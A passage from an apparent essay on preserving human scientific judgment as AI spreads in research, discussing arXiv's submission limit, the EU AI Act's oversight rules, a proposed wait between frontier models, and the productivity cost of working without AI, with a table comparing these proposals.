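So far the number of papers has not fallen since the limit began. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. However, October is a day longer, and there might have been more papers without the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

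Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time moderators have. Scientists who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author can lose half of a month's allowance because of a moderator's mistake.

Avasthi is right that a limit of two papers a month could delay good work. But readers also have to judge each paper, and AI does not give them more time. The limit still allows 24 papers a year, more than most scientists could write if they did most of the work themselves, so it mainly affects authors who rely heavily on help from AI or other people.

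Even a submission limit that worked perfectly would only reduce the load on people who can already judge research. Moderators with fewer papers could check each one more carefully, and might stay in better practice. But an author who submits two AI-written papers a month instead of ten may not have learned to do any of the work.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

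These articles don't set a minimum amount of practice or require anyone to test overseers without the AI. A hospital's overseer could be a doctor who was competent when appointed but has since lost the skill. The rules for pilots are stricter because they require recent practice.

The Act's oversight rules also leave out most research. The Act exempts AI built and supplied solely for scientific research and development. A general chatbot does not qualify for that exemption, but the oversight rules cover only high-risk uses. The Act's list of those uses includes deciding which students a university admits, but not refereeing papers, deciding which papers a journal publishes, or analysing research data.

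Lawmakers could extend the rules to research that affects the public, such as the evidence behind a new drug. They would first need a way to measure whether someone is competent to judge that research. Without one, overseers would probably earn a certificate just by attending a course.

### Waiting before the next model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to slow the process by which AI helps build stronger AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes that the leading companies accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

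A wait of this kind would give people time to use their skill but would do little to preserve it. In two or three months, experts could examine a model, repeat a company's safety tests, check whether its reviewers catch planted errors, and argue about what the results mean. But existing AI systems would keep writing code and analysing data during that time, so people would not go back to doing that work.

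The 90-day wait is also short compared with the time needed to train a judge. The doctoral training in the earlier example takes about six years, as long as 24 such waits. Even a much longer wait would train nobody unless students spent it doing research themselves.

The evaluators might stay in practice by looking for faults in one model after another. But there would be few of them, and even with assisted judging they would need to be skilled before they started. The proposal's main drawback is that it would delay whatever good the stronger model would do, and companies in countries without such a law could gain ground in the meantime.

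### The cost of falling behind

Scientists who practise without AI compete with scientists who use it. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis by Hao and colleagues (2026) of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. The analysis also linked AI use to a 5% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, so AI could benefit individual scientists while harming their field.

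The pressure to use AI is growing. In a global survey described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had enough training in using these tools. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) describes an arms race in which students, scientists and institutions may feel trapped.

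Some practice may still reduce a scientist's output only modestly. Suppose AI triples that output, which is probably an overestimate because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. A scientist who worked without it one day in 20 would lose about 3% of their output. The loss would be 13% at one day in five, and two thirds if they gave up AI entirely. Most established scientists could therefore manage a day of practice each month, but a student who did everything without AI would find it hard to compete for jobs.

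Funders could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring the same practice from everyone they support. A rule in one country would still leave its scientists slightly behind those elsewhere. The rule would also need a test that people could not pass by secretly using AI, or those who ignored the rule would gain the most.

The table compares the proposals. The costs and the strength of the evidence are judgements, since no study has compared the proposals directly.

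| Proposal | Type of loss it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI-off sessions | Deskilling; never-skilling in trainees | Weak and mixed | Low for scientists; some missed growths if doctors practise on patients |
| Monitoring results before, during and after AI | Detects deskilling but does not prevent it | Expert opinion | Moderate: years of records, and possibly a period without AI |
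| Simulated disagreements with AI | Mis-skilling; also automation bias | Untested | Moderate: realistic cases with known answers |
| Reproducing known results by hand | Never-skilling | Indirect, from short experiments | Moderate: perhaps three months per student, and more in a laboratory |
| Assistants that ask questions | Never-skilling | Moderate that they reduce harm; none that they beat learning without AI | Low: slower answers |
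| Human descriptions of AI proofs | Deskilling and never-skilling | Untested | High for very long proofs |
| Public laboratories | Deskilling and never-skilling, if staff do the research themselves | Untested | High: salaries and computing |
| arXiv's limit on submissions | None directly; reduces the load on judges | Weak: submissions rose in the first month | Low for most authors; delays for the most prolific |
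| The EU's oversight rules | Deskilling, if organisations check competence repeatedly | Untested | Low for research, most of which they don't cover |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days between models | None directly; gives judges more time | Untested | Possibly high: delayed benefits and lost ground to competitors |
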